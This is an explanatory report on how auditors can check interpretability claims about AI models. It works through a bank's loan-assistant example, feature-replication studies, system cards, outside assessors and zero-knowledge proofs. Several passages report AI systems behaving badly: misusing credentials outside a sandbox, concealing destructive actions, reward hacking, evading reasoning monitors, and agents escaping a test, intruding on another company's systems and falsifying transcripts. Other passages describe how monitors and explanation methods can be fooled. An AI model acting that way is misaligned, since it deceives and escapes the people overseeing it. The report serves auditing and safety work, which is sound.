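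Craver replies that many networks of this kind are only evidence that a mechanism exists and do not explain anything, just as a barometer indicates a storm without explaining it. In brain research, a network's points may be regions that are merely convenient to measure, and its connections may be correlations between their signals. Other mechanists hold that topology is simply the organisation of a mechanism's parts.

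Kostić answers that if organisation explains something while everything else about the parts stays fixed, the explanation is topological. He and Kareem Khalifa propose that a network model is mechanistic only if its points stand for a mechanism's parts and activities, its connections stand for their interactions, the model specifies how their organisation produces the behaviour, and the behaviour belongs to a higher level than the parts. A model that fails any of these requirements but satisfies T1 to T4 is topological and not mechanistic. Kostić's example is epilepsy, where the likelihood of a seizure varies with how strongly brain regions are synchronised, even though the anatomical connections stay the same.

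Mechanists also object that topological explanations can be reversed. In an example from the philosopher Philippe Huneman, ecosystems survive the random loss of species because they are small-world networks, which are stable when random members disappear. The same facts imply that an unstable ecosystem is not such a network, but its instability does not explain its network structure. Kostić answers that the reversed version fails his conditions, for instance because instability is not a topological property.

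That answer addresses the logic, but it does not help with most of the AI studies, because their difficulty is meeting T3. Craver's objection applies directly to the graph that Corneanu and colleagues used, since its connections were correlations between activations. The epilepsy example raises the same question, because whatever synchronises the brain regions might also cause the seizures. Kostić's infection example is stronger, because changing the contacts changes the route the disease can take.

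Some philosophers take a middle position. Lauren Ross accepts that a topological explanation can also be causal if its connections stand for causal interactions. Rabiza thinks topological, mechanistic and mixed explanations suit different questions. The loop of edge filters seems to be a mixed case, because its arrangement may matter only if the filters detect edges.

Researchers can edit almost anything in a neural network, unlike in a brain or an ecosystem, so experiments could settle some of these disputes. The bank's supplier could patch the activations of refused letters to move them across the gap in several directions, and compare the results with moves of the same length that stayed on one side. If the decision changed whenever a letter crossed the gap, regardless of which features were changed to move it, the bank would learn something from the topological explanation that it couldn't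 learn from any single feature. If the decision changed only when letters crossed in one direction, the feature along that direction would be the better explanation.

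## Repeating the study with new seeds, data and teams

Suppose the bank asks for a repeat of the supplier's study of "financial distress". Someone could rerun the supplier's code, retrain with a different random seed, use different letters, or have a new team check the claim with its own tests. These repeats catch different errors, so a supplier who reports a successful replication should also report what changed.

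| What changes | Errors the repeat can expose | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same code, data and seed) | Missing files, unreported settings, wrongly copied results | Bugs in the code, luck, a wrong interpretation |
| The random seed | A result that depended on chance in training | Bugs, and quirks of the data |
| The data | A result that holds only for certain texts or prompts | Bugs, and a method that misleads on any data |
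| The team, with its own code and analysis | Bugs, selective choices, an interpretation that only one team would reach | Errors in anything the teams share |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. Researchers can change the seed of the model under study or of the interpretability tool, such as a sparse autoencoder. Retraining the model with a new seed tests whether an explanation holds for models of that kind. The bank has only one assistant, so it mainly needs new seeds for the tool.

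### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on tasks from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was equivalent to combining shuffles of five cards, of which there are 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other.

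Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix (a square grid of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices M(a) and M(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When c is correct, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the network they studied most closely, scores of this form for two kinds of matrix explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs. They also reported finding the multiplied matrices in the hidden layer, and removing what they treated as noise did no harm.

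Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and trained 128 networks on the same task, but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. More than 99 per cent of neurons sorted shuffles, at least to some degree, into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that moves the card in place 1 to place 5.

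Their example neuron checks whether the combined shuffle makes that move. It gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes:

(value of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 5) − (value of the place to which the first shuffle moves the card from place 1)

If the two places are the same, the result is zero and the card ends up in place 5. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2, but the second moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, which means the card ends up elsewhere. The hidden layer turns negative numbers into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. A nonzero result counts against every answer that puts the card in place 5. With enough checks of this kind, only one shuffle remains.

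Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it at 100 per cent. When they replaced the hidden layer's function with the absolute value, the networks' already tiny error fell further, as the account predicts. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and they could not reproduce the rest.

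### How a third team reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the same task and studied how the neurons worked together. (This is not the Wu in the patching dispute.) They found that the networks' weights contained sets of vectors that the matrices only rearranged, a structure both earlier teams had missed. In the main case there were five vectors, evenly spaced like the corners of a four-dimensional tetrahedron.

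This structure explains both sets of observations. The weights come from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. Many shuffles move a given corner to the same place, so a neuron built on that corner gives them all the same value, as Stander and colleagues observed. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, and the neurons' combined output is highest for the correct answer. Each earlier team had described a real property of single neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons produced the answer together.

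Wu and colleagues then used the method of Gross and colleagues to turn explanations into proofs of accuracy. The proof from the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The proof from their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. Their account also explained why networks in the first paper had learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the other.

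They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true. The results went in the same direction as before, so the original interventions were weak evidence for that account.

Lan and colleagues, who use the dispute to argue for auditing, conclude that the first two papers were partly right but not comparable because of their methods. Both papers studied the same task and type of network, so the disagreement came from the analysis. One team had looked for matrices and the other for sets of shuffles, and much of their evidence fit both explanations.

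The third paper's proof guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that 45 of the 100 departed from the paper's account. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. A guarantee of 0 per cent does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to translate that account into a proof themselves and acknowledge that they may have relied too heavily on worst-case assumptions. The strongest evidence for their own account is that it covers both earlier findings, explains the puzzle about the matrices, and gives tight guarantees for many networks.

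### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic that networks solve with waves. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that two designs of transformer learned different mechanisms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. In both, each number is a point on a circle. If the inputs have angles α and β, the Clock adds the angles, which gives another point on the circle. The Pizza adds the points' coordinates:

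(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The result can lie anywhere in a disc. Its distance from the centre depends on the gap between the two inputs, so when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the result is near the centre, where their sum is hard to read.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested whether the two mechanisms differ. Persistent homology should be able to distinguish a circle from a disc because only the circle has a loop. The team trained hundreds of networks, including 100 seeds for each model in the topological test, and also examined trained models that the 2023 team published.

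In both designs, the values entering the first layer of neurons mostly formed discs. In the published Clock and Pizza models, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks, and that both designs use the same algorithm.

Finding the disc in the published models is good evidence that the disagreement did not come from new training runs. The topology would be weak evidence by itself, because a disc, like a solid ball or a single point, has no holes. The argument also relies on the measured dimensions and on a formula for the neurons' inputs. Persistent homology also misclassified some rings with small holes in the output layer as discs, as inspection by hand showed.

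Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on which differences researchers ignore. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in the same family because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. A researcher studying which inputs a network handles poorly might still treat them as different, since only the disc has the weak spot at its centre.

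### How many autoencoder features return

The closest test for the bank's feature is to train another sparse autoencoder on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

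Two dictionaries trained with different seeds for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries trained for the small model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries using ReLU, an older design, were more stable across seeds than those using TopK.

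On average, features that appeared under more seeds had better labels, but a good label did not guarantee that a feature would reappear under another seed. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match under another seed responded to fragments inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This figure is higher than the others but hard to compare with them, because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions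 far more than removing unstable ones, even though the study removed four times as many unstable features to offset how rarely they activate.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations, so they were not pure noise. Two surveyors could similarly map the same field using different directions, one using north and east and the other using the lines of its fences. If "financial distress" is such a feature, the assistant may contain the information without dividing it up as the supplier's dictionary does.

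Dictionary size also affects which features appear. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to see whether they added anything new. About a third of the features were missing from the smaller dictionary, which is the result Lin and Liu cite. A feature can be missing because the smaller dictionary has no room for it, so its absence does not show that it is false.

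Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features and found that many features from the larger dictionary were combinations of features found in a smaller one. They suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, so a supplier who says the assistant has "a feature for financial distress" should also state the size of the dictionary.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with one designed for 500 million tokens. In one popular design for Gemma 2, 2 per cent of features closely matched the full version after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data came close to the full version on reconstruction and several other standard tests.

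The overlap might be even lower with new seeds. Ghosh and colleagues show three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

Changing the kind of text can remove the feature a team cares about. In the example from Lee and colleagues, the refusal feature did not carry over from chats to web text. An autoencoder learns from the activations its training texts produce, so it can miss or misdescribe what the model does with other texts. The supplier should therefore repeat its analysis on loan letters, even if it has already shown that the feature is stable across seeds on chat data.

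Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable a dictionary's features are across seeds, alongside its reconstruction error. They add that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. An auditor looking for a rare fault is therefore likely to depend on the less reproducible features.

### Replication projects

Few groups repeat other people's studies as their main work. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. It ran a summer fellowship for this work in 2026. One of its results was that Google's findings on monitoring models through their written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those Google had tested. This supports a claim about models' written reasoning rather than about features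 or circuits.

The fellows found that some code was incomplete or unavailable and that some settings differed from those in the papers. Once a replication works, rerunning it on a newer model can take a single command and usually costs less than $5,000, although checking and writing up the results takes longer. A newer model's training data may also include the original paper, which could lead the model to recognise the test.

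Many smaller checks never become papers. Lan and colleagues note that these checks end up in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, and propose a public platform to collect them. A bank that searches only published papers could easily miss a failed attempt to reproduce its supplier's result.

### Agreement through a shared method

Two teams can agree because they made the same mistake. Another team that repeated only the coset interventions would probably have got the same results and reported a successful replication, even though the interventions would have given much the same results on a network for which the explanation was false.

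A shared tool can cause the same problem. Gemma Scope is a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. One team used it to match features between neighbouring layers and reported good matches. DeepMind's researchers later told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the matches. Many teams could have repeated the analysis with the same files and found the same agreement.

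Teams can also share people. Jason Gross, the lead author of the earlier paper on compact proofs, advised the team that used such proofs to judge the two accounts of shuffling. Anyone can still check the proofs, but a team with a different way of scoring explanations would provide a more independent test.

If two consultants both used the supplier's dictionary and had the same language model write the labels, they would probably both find "financial distress". The bank would learn more if one trained a new dictionary on loan letters with another seed, and the other tested the claim without a dictionary, by patching activations between letters that differed only in the applicant's finances.

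## Evidence from developers, firms and outside assessors

The bank can hire consultants to repeat the supplier's study, but the consultants need the supplier's permission to examine the loan assistant's internals. Similarly, the large AI developers usually let customers send a model text and read its replies, but not record its activations. Most evidence about the internals of the strongest models therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

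### Findings in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards repeatedly included white-box tests, which examine a model's internals as well as its output. Several of these tests checked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Good test results can be misleading if a model suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did,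 which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

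A score of 6 implies that awareness influenced a choice, but a judge can connect the two in a readout without showing that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that such readouts did not help an AI predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The figure also doesn't show what effect the awareness had, and cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

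Researchers could answer that objection by suppressing the internal state, rerunning the same scenarios and counting how many actions change. Anthropic has used this kind of intervention before. Its April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes tests that measure and inhibit unspoken evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's June 2026 card also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. The April card had similar evidence for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of that card's alignment chapter, representations of rule violation and concealment were active during such actions even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them.

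The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes how Anthropic searches for such cases. Researchers choose concepts such as deception, use contrasting pairs of texts to find matching sparse autoencoder features, and run those features over transcripts from training. They keep the transcripts whose activation exceeds the 99th percentile, group them and read them. If the percentile is calculated from the same transcripts, about 1 per cent will always be flagged, even if the model is harmless. The evidence is therefore what the researchers find when they read the flagged transcripts.

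Saying that a model was "aware" is also a stronger claim than saying that a feature was "active". A feature labelled "concealment" might activate on any text about deleting files. A useful control would be to measure the feature on transcripts in which the user had asked the model to delete the same files. If it were equally active there, its activity would not indicate that the model recognised its action as wrong.

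The April card makes a stronger, causal claim. *Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that positive emotions make the model act impulsively, with less deliberation. To support this claim, researchers have to change the activations that represent the emotion and measure what the model then does.

Outsiders cannot rerun any of these tests on the Claude models without Anthropic's help. They can test the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, but they cannot check what the method found in Claude. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks or on configurations the public cannot use. It adds that this is common among leading developers, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models.

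OpenAI has its own reason to look inside its models. Its November 2026 card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. However, methods that examine a model's internals may not be ready to replace it. In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged that most of the field's techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, such as those of large models carrying out long tasks.

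### A bank's monitor for AI agents

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, have published one of the most detailed studies from a regulated firm. Their May 2026 paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, describes a monitor for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps and can use tools such as databases or email. An agent that skips a necessary lookup or sends a wrong instruction can cause harm before anybody reads the logs, so the monitor makes its judgement before each action:

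1. It averages the activations for the last 32 tokens at several layers.
2. Sparse autoencoders turn these averages into features.
3. One probe estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the tool call would be of low, medium or high risk.
4. The firm could then allow the action, send it to a person or block it.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on a public collection of agent tasks from Nvidia and tested them on tasks they held back. They used two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They also trained probes directly on the activations, without autoencoders. The table also includes the score from always giving the most common answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

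| Percentage correct | With autoencoder | Directly on activations | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS | 75.3 | 81.8 | 51.5 |
| Tool needed, Gemma | 71.4 | 81.0 | 50.9 |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS | 90.3 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| Risk level, Gemma | 88.5 | 96.3 | 86.7 |

The probes for tool need clearly learned something about when a tool is needed. The risk scores look better but are less impressive, because a monitor that rated every call low-risk would have been right almost 90 per cent of the time. The GPT-OSS monitor rated 17 of the 69 high-risk calls as low-risk, and those are the errors a bank would worry about most.

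Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the direct probes are more accurate. They prefer the autoencoder because it lets an auditor see which features triggered a warning. But the labels of the leading features for tool need include "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". An auditor would learn little from these about why the agent needed a tool.

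The leading features for risk make more sense, since many concern passwords and accounts. However, Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords in the tools' names, and the high level includes tools for logging in and changing passwords. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the subject of a request rather than its danger.

It is also unclear whether the monitor detects the model's decision. The training labels recorded whether the task called for a tool, not whether the model was about to use one. When the researchers let GPT-OSS carry out the tasks, it failed to call a tool in 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these failures, about the same share as for all steps that required a tool. Perhaps it mostly detects what the request requires, which a classifier could also learn from the text alone. Comparing the probe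 with such a classifier would show how much the activations add.

The paper's ablation test does not settle this. Setting the ten leading features to zero changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in 4 of 10 steps, while removing random features had almost no effect. But Tatsat and Shater changed only the probe's input. Removing the features a linear probe relies on most will usually change the probe's output, whatever the model itself does with them. They state this limitation and leave interventions on the model to future work.

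The monitor also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. On a second public benchmark, the GPT-OSS probe for tool need was correct in almost 88 per cent of steps, but the risk probe was correct in only 46.6 per cent. In one trading example, it rated all five steps as high-risk, including one that only looked up account information.

An outsider could repeat most of this study because its models, autoencoders and datasets are public. A reader can also find an error in the paper without rerunning anything. The main results give the risk probes F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.62. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and here it counts each risk level equally. The paper's own tables of right and wrong answers give scores of 0.70 and 0.67, which match its appendix. The error makes the probes look worse than they were, but an auditor should still ask which figures are final.

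The study supports a predictive claim about two open models but does not report that Barclays uses the monitor. In an earlier paper, also called *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that financial firms had not yet widely adopted such methods. They said the views were their own and not necessarily the bank's. The trade publication Risk.net published *Beyond the Black Box* in September 2026. A month later, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed Tatsat and Shater about monitoring AI in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

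### A medical case

In an older example from medicine, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*) used explanations to expose a fault in image classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source.

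Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the markers that show left and right. The classifiers then did worse on images from other hospitals, which supported the suspicion that they relied on shortcuts. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at another hospital may miss a shortcut, because it may work there too.

### Who outside the developer can check

An outside assessor's findings depend on both access and independence. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the parameters, source code and training procedures. "Outside-the-box" access covers the wider context, such as training data. Testing a claim about a feature requires at least white-box access, or a developer willing to record and change activations for the assessor.

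Anthropic announced the closest arrangement of this kind in its October 2026 statement, *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

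OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and, depending on its needs, may see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question OpenAI's researchers. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

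Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms, which are unusually specific. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The team will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

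OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so readers may learn what Apollo concluded without being able to check it.

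Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The difference matters for interpretability because an assessor with a fixed scope may be unable to follow up an unexpected internal signal.

A 2026 investigation shows what an assessor can and cannot do without internal evidence. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read this material, so its findings also depended on how well those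 models read it.

The agents had tried to learn how to falsify their transcripts. METR estimated that they had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful attempts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". METR also could not query the main model involved. Henry concludes that nobody appears to have read the model's internals during or after the incident. The transcripts gave investigators a detailed account, but the investigators had no independent record of the model's computation to compare it with.

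### What a rerun requires

The assessor's access has to cover everything that affects the result. The table applies this to claims about features and probes.

| What the assessor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The weights, or a way to record and change activations | Text output alone cannot confirm an internal claim, and recording alone cannot support a causal one |
| The dictionary or probe, including its seed and training data | A newly trained dictionary may not contain the same features |
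| The prompts, their labels and the rules for choosing them | The developer may have left out cases that did not fit |
| The code and settings, including layers, thresholds and the type of ablation | Reasonable changes to any of these can change the result |
| The exact model version, with its system instructions and filters | The customer may be using a different model from the one in the study |

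Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that differed from the one Anthropic released. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A finding about the model's features could therefore apply to both products, but a finding about which requests they refuse might not.

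If a supplier will not release its weights, it could run the assessor's code on its own computers and return the results. The assessor should then choose the prompts and include controls with known answers. Otherwise the supplier could return results from a different model, or only from selected runs, and the assessor could not tell.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Diakopoulos warns that conflicts of interest can reduce the quality of an audit, and suggests that a product team's review of its own work is better called an evaluation. A developer's evidence can still be useful. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure could reduce customers' trust in its safety tests, so the company is unlikely to have invented or exaggerated it. Internal evidence that helps a developer justify a release deserves more caution.

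Outside assessors can have interests too. In *Models know when they're reward hacking*, Goodfire (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The company built probes to detect this signal. This evidence supports the claim that the signal predicts cheating, which is weaker than the title's claim that models know they are cheating. Goodfire also sells the interpretability platform it will use in its assessment of OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to show that its tools work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having another assessor test the same claims without Goodfire's probes.

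### How a chosen explanation can hide a bad model

A supplier can mislead the bank without making anything up. Suppose the loan assistant reads 1,000 letters and refuses 300 applicants, 280 because they are in financial distress and 20 because they live in a particular district. The explanation "the assistant refuses people in financial distress" matches the assistant's decision on 980 letters, or 98 per cent. The 20 it gets wrong are from the applicants whom the assistant treated unfairly.

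Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) called this practice "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization*. They searched many simple rule sets that imitated a model's decisions and selected those that appeared fairer than the model. When many explanations fit almost equally well, a supplier can choose the most flattering one. The bank should therefore check which cases the explanation gets wrong and compare error rates between groups of applicants, instead of relying on the overall match.

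A developer could also build a model that behaves differently when someone tries to explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues attacked two popular methods that explain a decision by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble real data, so the researchers built a classifier that detected them and applied a harmless rule, while deciding real cases using a sensitive characteristic such as race. The methods then reported the harmless rule as the basis for the classifier's decisions.

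Activation patching has a similar weakness in principle, because a developer could build a model that responds differently in the unnatural states that patching sometimes creates. Testing explanations on pairs of realistic letters makes this kind of deception harder.

Someone who knows which monitor is used can also try to evade it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for inputs that made a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Against probes for harmful requests, the attacks could often reduce detection from 100 per cent to zero while getting harmful answers about 90 per cent of the time. The attackers could optimise against the monitor, which an ordinary user usually cannot. But a supplier may produce the same effect by accident if it trains a model until the supplier's own probe no longer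 flags it. An assessor should therefore keep at least one test that the supplier has never used in training.

### What a cryptographic proof adds

A supplier may refuse to reveal its model because the parameters are a trade secret. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the parameters and a random number. The code does not reveal the parameters, but the supplier cannot later claim that it was made from different ones.

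The supplier can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a letter x, a decision y and an explanation e, the statement is:

there are parameters θ and a random number r such that c = Commit(θ, r), y = f(θ, x) and e = E(θ, x, s)

c is the published commitment, f is the model, E is the explanation method and s is the seed for any random choices the method makes. If the bank's computer accepts the proof, the bank knows that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model, so the supplier cannot have written a more agreeable explanation by hand or calculated one from a different model.

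Yadav and colleagues built such a system in *ExpProof* (2025) for LIME, one of the methods that Slack and colleagues had fooled, and tested it on neural networks and random forests. Producing a proof takes much more computation than the calculation it verifies, so doing this for a large language model with a sparse autoencoder would be far harder.

The proof also does not make the explanation faithful. If a supplier committed to the deceptive classifier that Slack and colleagues built, it could validly prove that LIME had produced the harmless explanation, even though that explanation was false. Similarly, a proof that "financial distress" was the most active feature for a letter would not show that the feature was labelled correctly or caused the refusal.

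The supplier must not choose the seed either. Suppose an unstable method gives a flattering explanation for one seed in 20. A supplier that tries 60 seeds has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such explanation, and can then publish a valid proof for it. The bank should have someone other than the supplier fix the seed, the method and the choice of letters before the supplier sees any results. The bank also needs proofs for real decisions, because the supplier could commit to one model and run another.

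### Whether internal evidence must end in behaviour

Some safety researchers think auditors will believe an internal finding only if it leads to something they can observe. Feature labels are often wrong and explanations leave out much of what a model does, while anyone can understand a transcript in which a model deletes evidence. A finding that predicts no difference in behaviour is also hard to refute. On this view, interpretability may help investigators decide where to look, but they still have to produce the bad behaviour, and methods that need fewer resources may find it just as well. The auditing games give this argument considerable support, because well-designed questioning often beat internal tools in them.

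The opposing argument is that some faults may not appear in any test. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Henry argues that a model can defeat a test by behaving differently when watched, but that this does not obviously defeat a method that reads its computation. Tests can also miss faults that involve no deception. If an X-ray classifier relies on a shortcut that works at every hospital in the test, the shortcut will not reduce its accuracy there.

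How much evidence is enough also depends on who has to act on it. A developer's safety team might reasonably delay a release over an unexplained internal signal, since a delay is easy to reverse. A supervisor who wants to ban a model, or a customer who wants to end a contract, will usually need evidence that the developer cannot dismiss as a misreading of a feature.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because an intervention on the model also produces observable behaviour. If researchers suppress a model's representation of being tested and the model starts to misuse credentials, an auditor can count the misuses without accepting the researchers' label for the representation. Verification is harder when nobody can produce the behaviour, even with an intervention, because the evidence then rests on how often the same method has been right about other models, including harmless ones.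 That record is still weakest for faults that developers did not plant.

For most of its questions, the bank can test the assistant's behaviour. The consultants can send the assistant pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's district and count the refusals, whatever the supplier calls its feature. Internal evidence would be more useful if the assistant treated these pairs correctly but the consultants suspected it had recognised the test.

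## What laws, supervisors and audit standards ask for

Tests on pairs of letters may also satisfy the law. As of December 2026, none of the main rules for banks in Europe, the United States, Britain or Canada requires evidence from inside a model, though a few require the explanation to be accurate. A rule can require an explanation, an accurate explanation, or proof that the explanation is accurate. The supplier's page about "financial distress" might satisfy a rule that requires only an explanation, but a rule that required proof would oblige the supplier to change the feature and count the refusals.

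### Explanation in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The loan assistant belongs in this group if its applicants are individuals rather than companies. In the Act's terms, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Three articles deal with explanation:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
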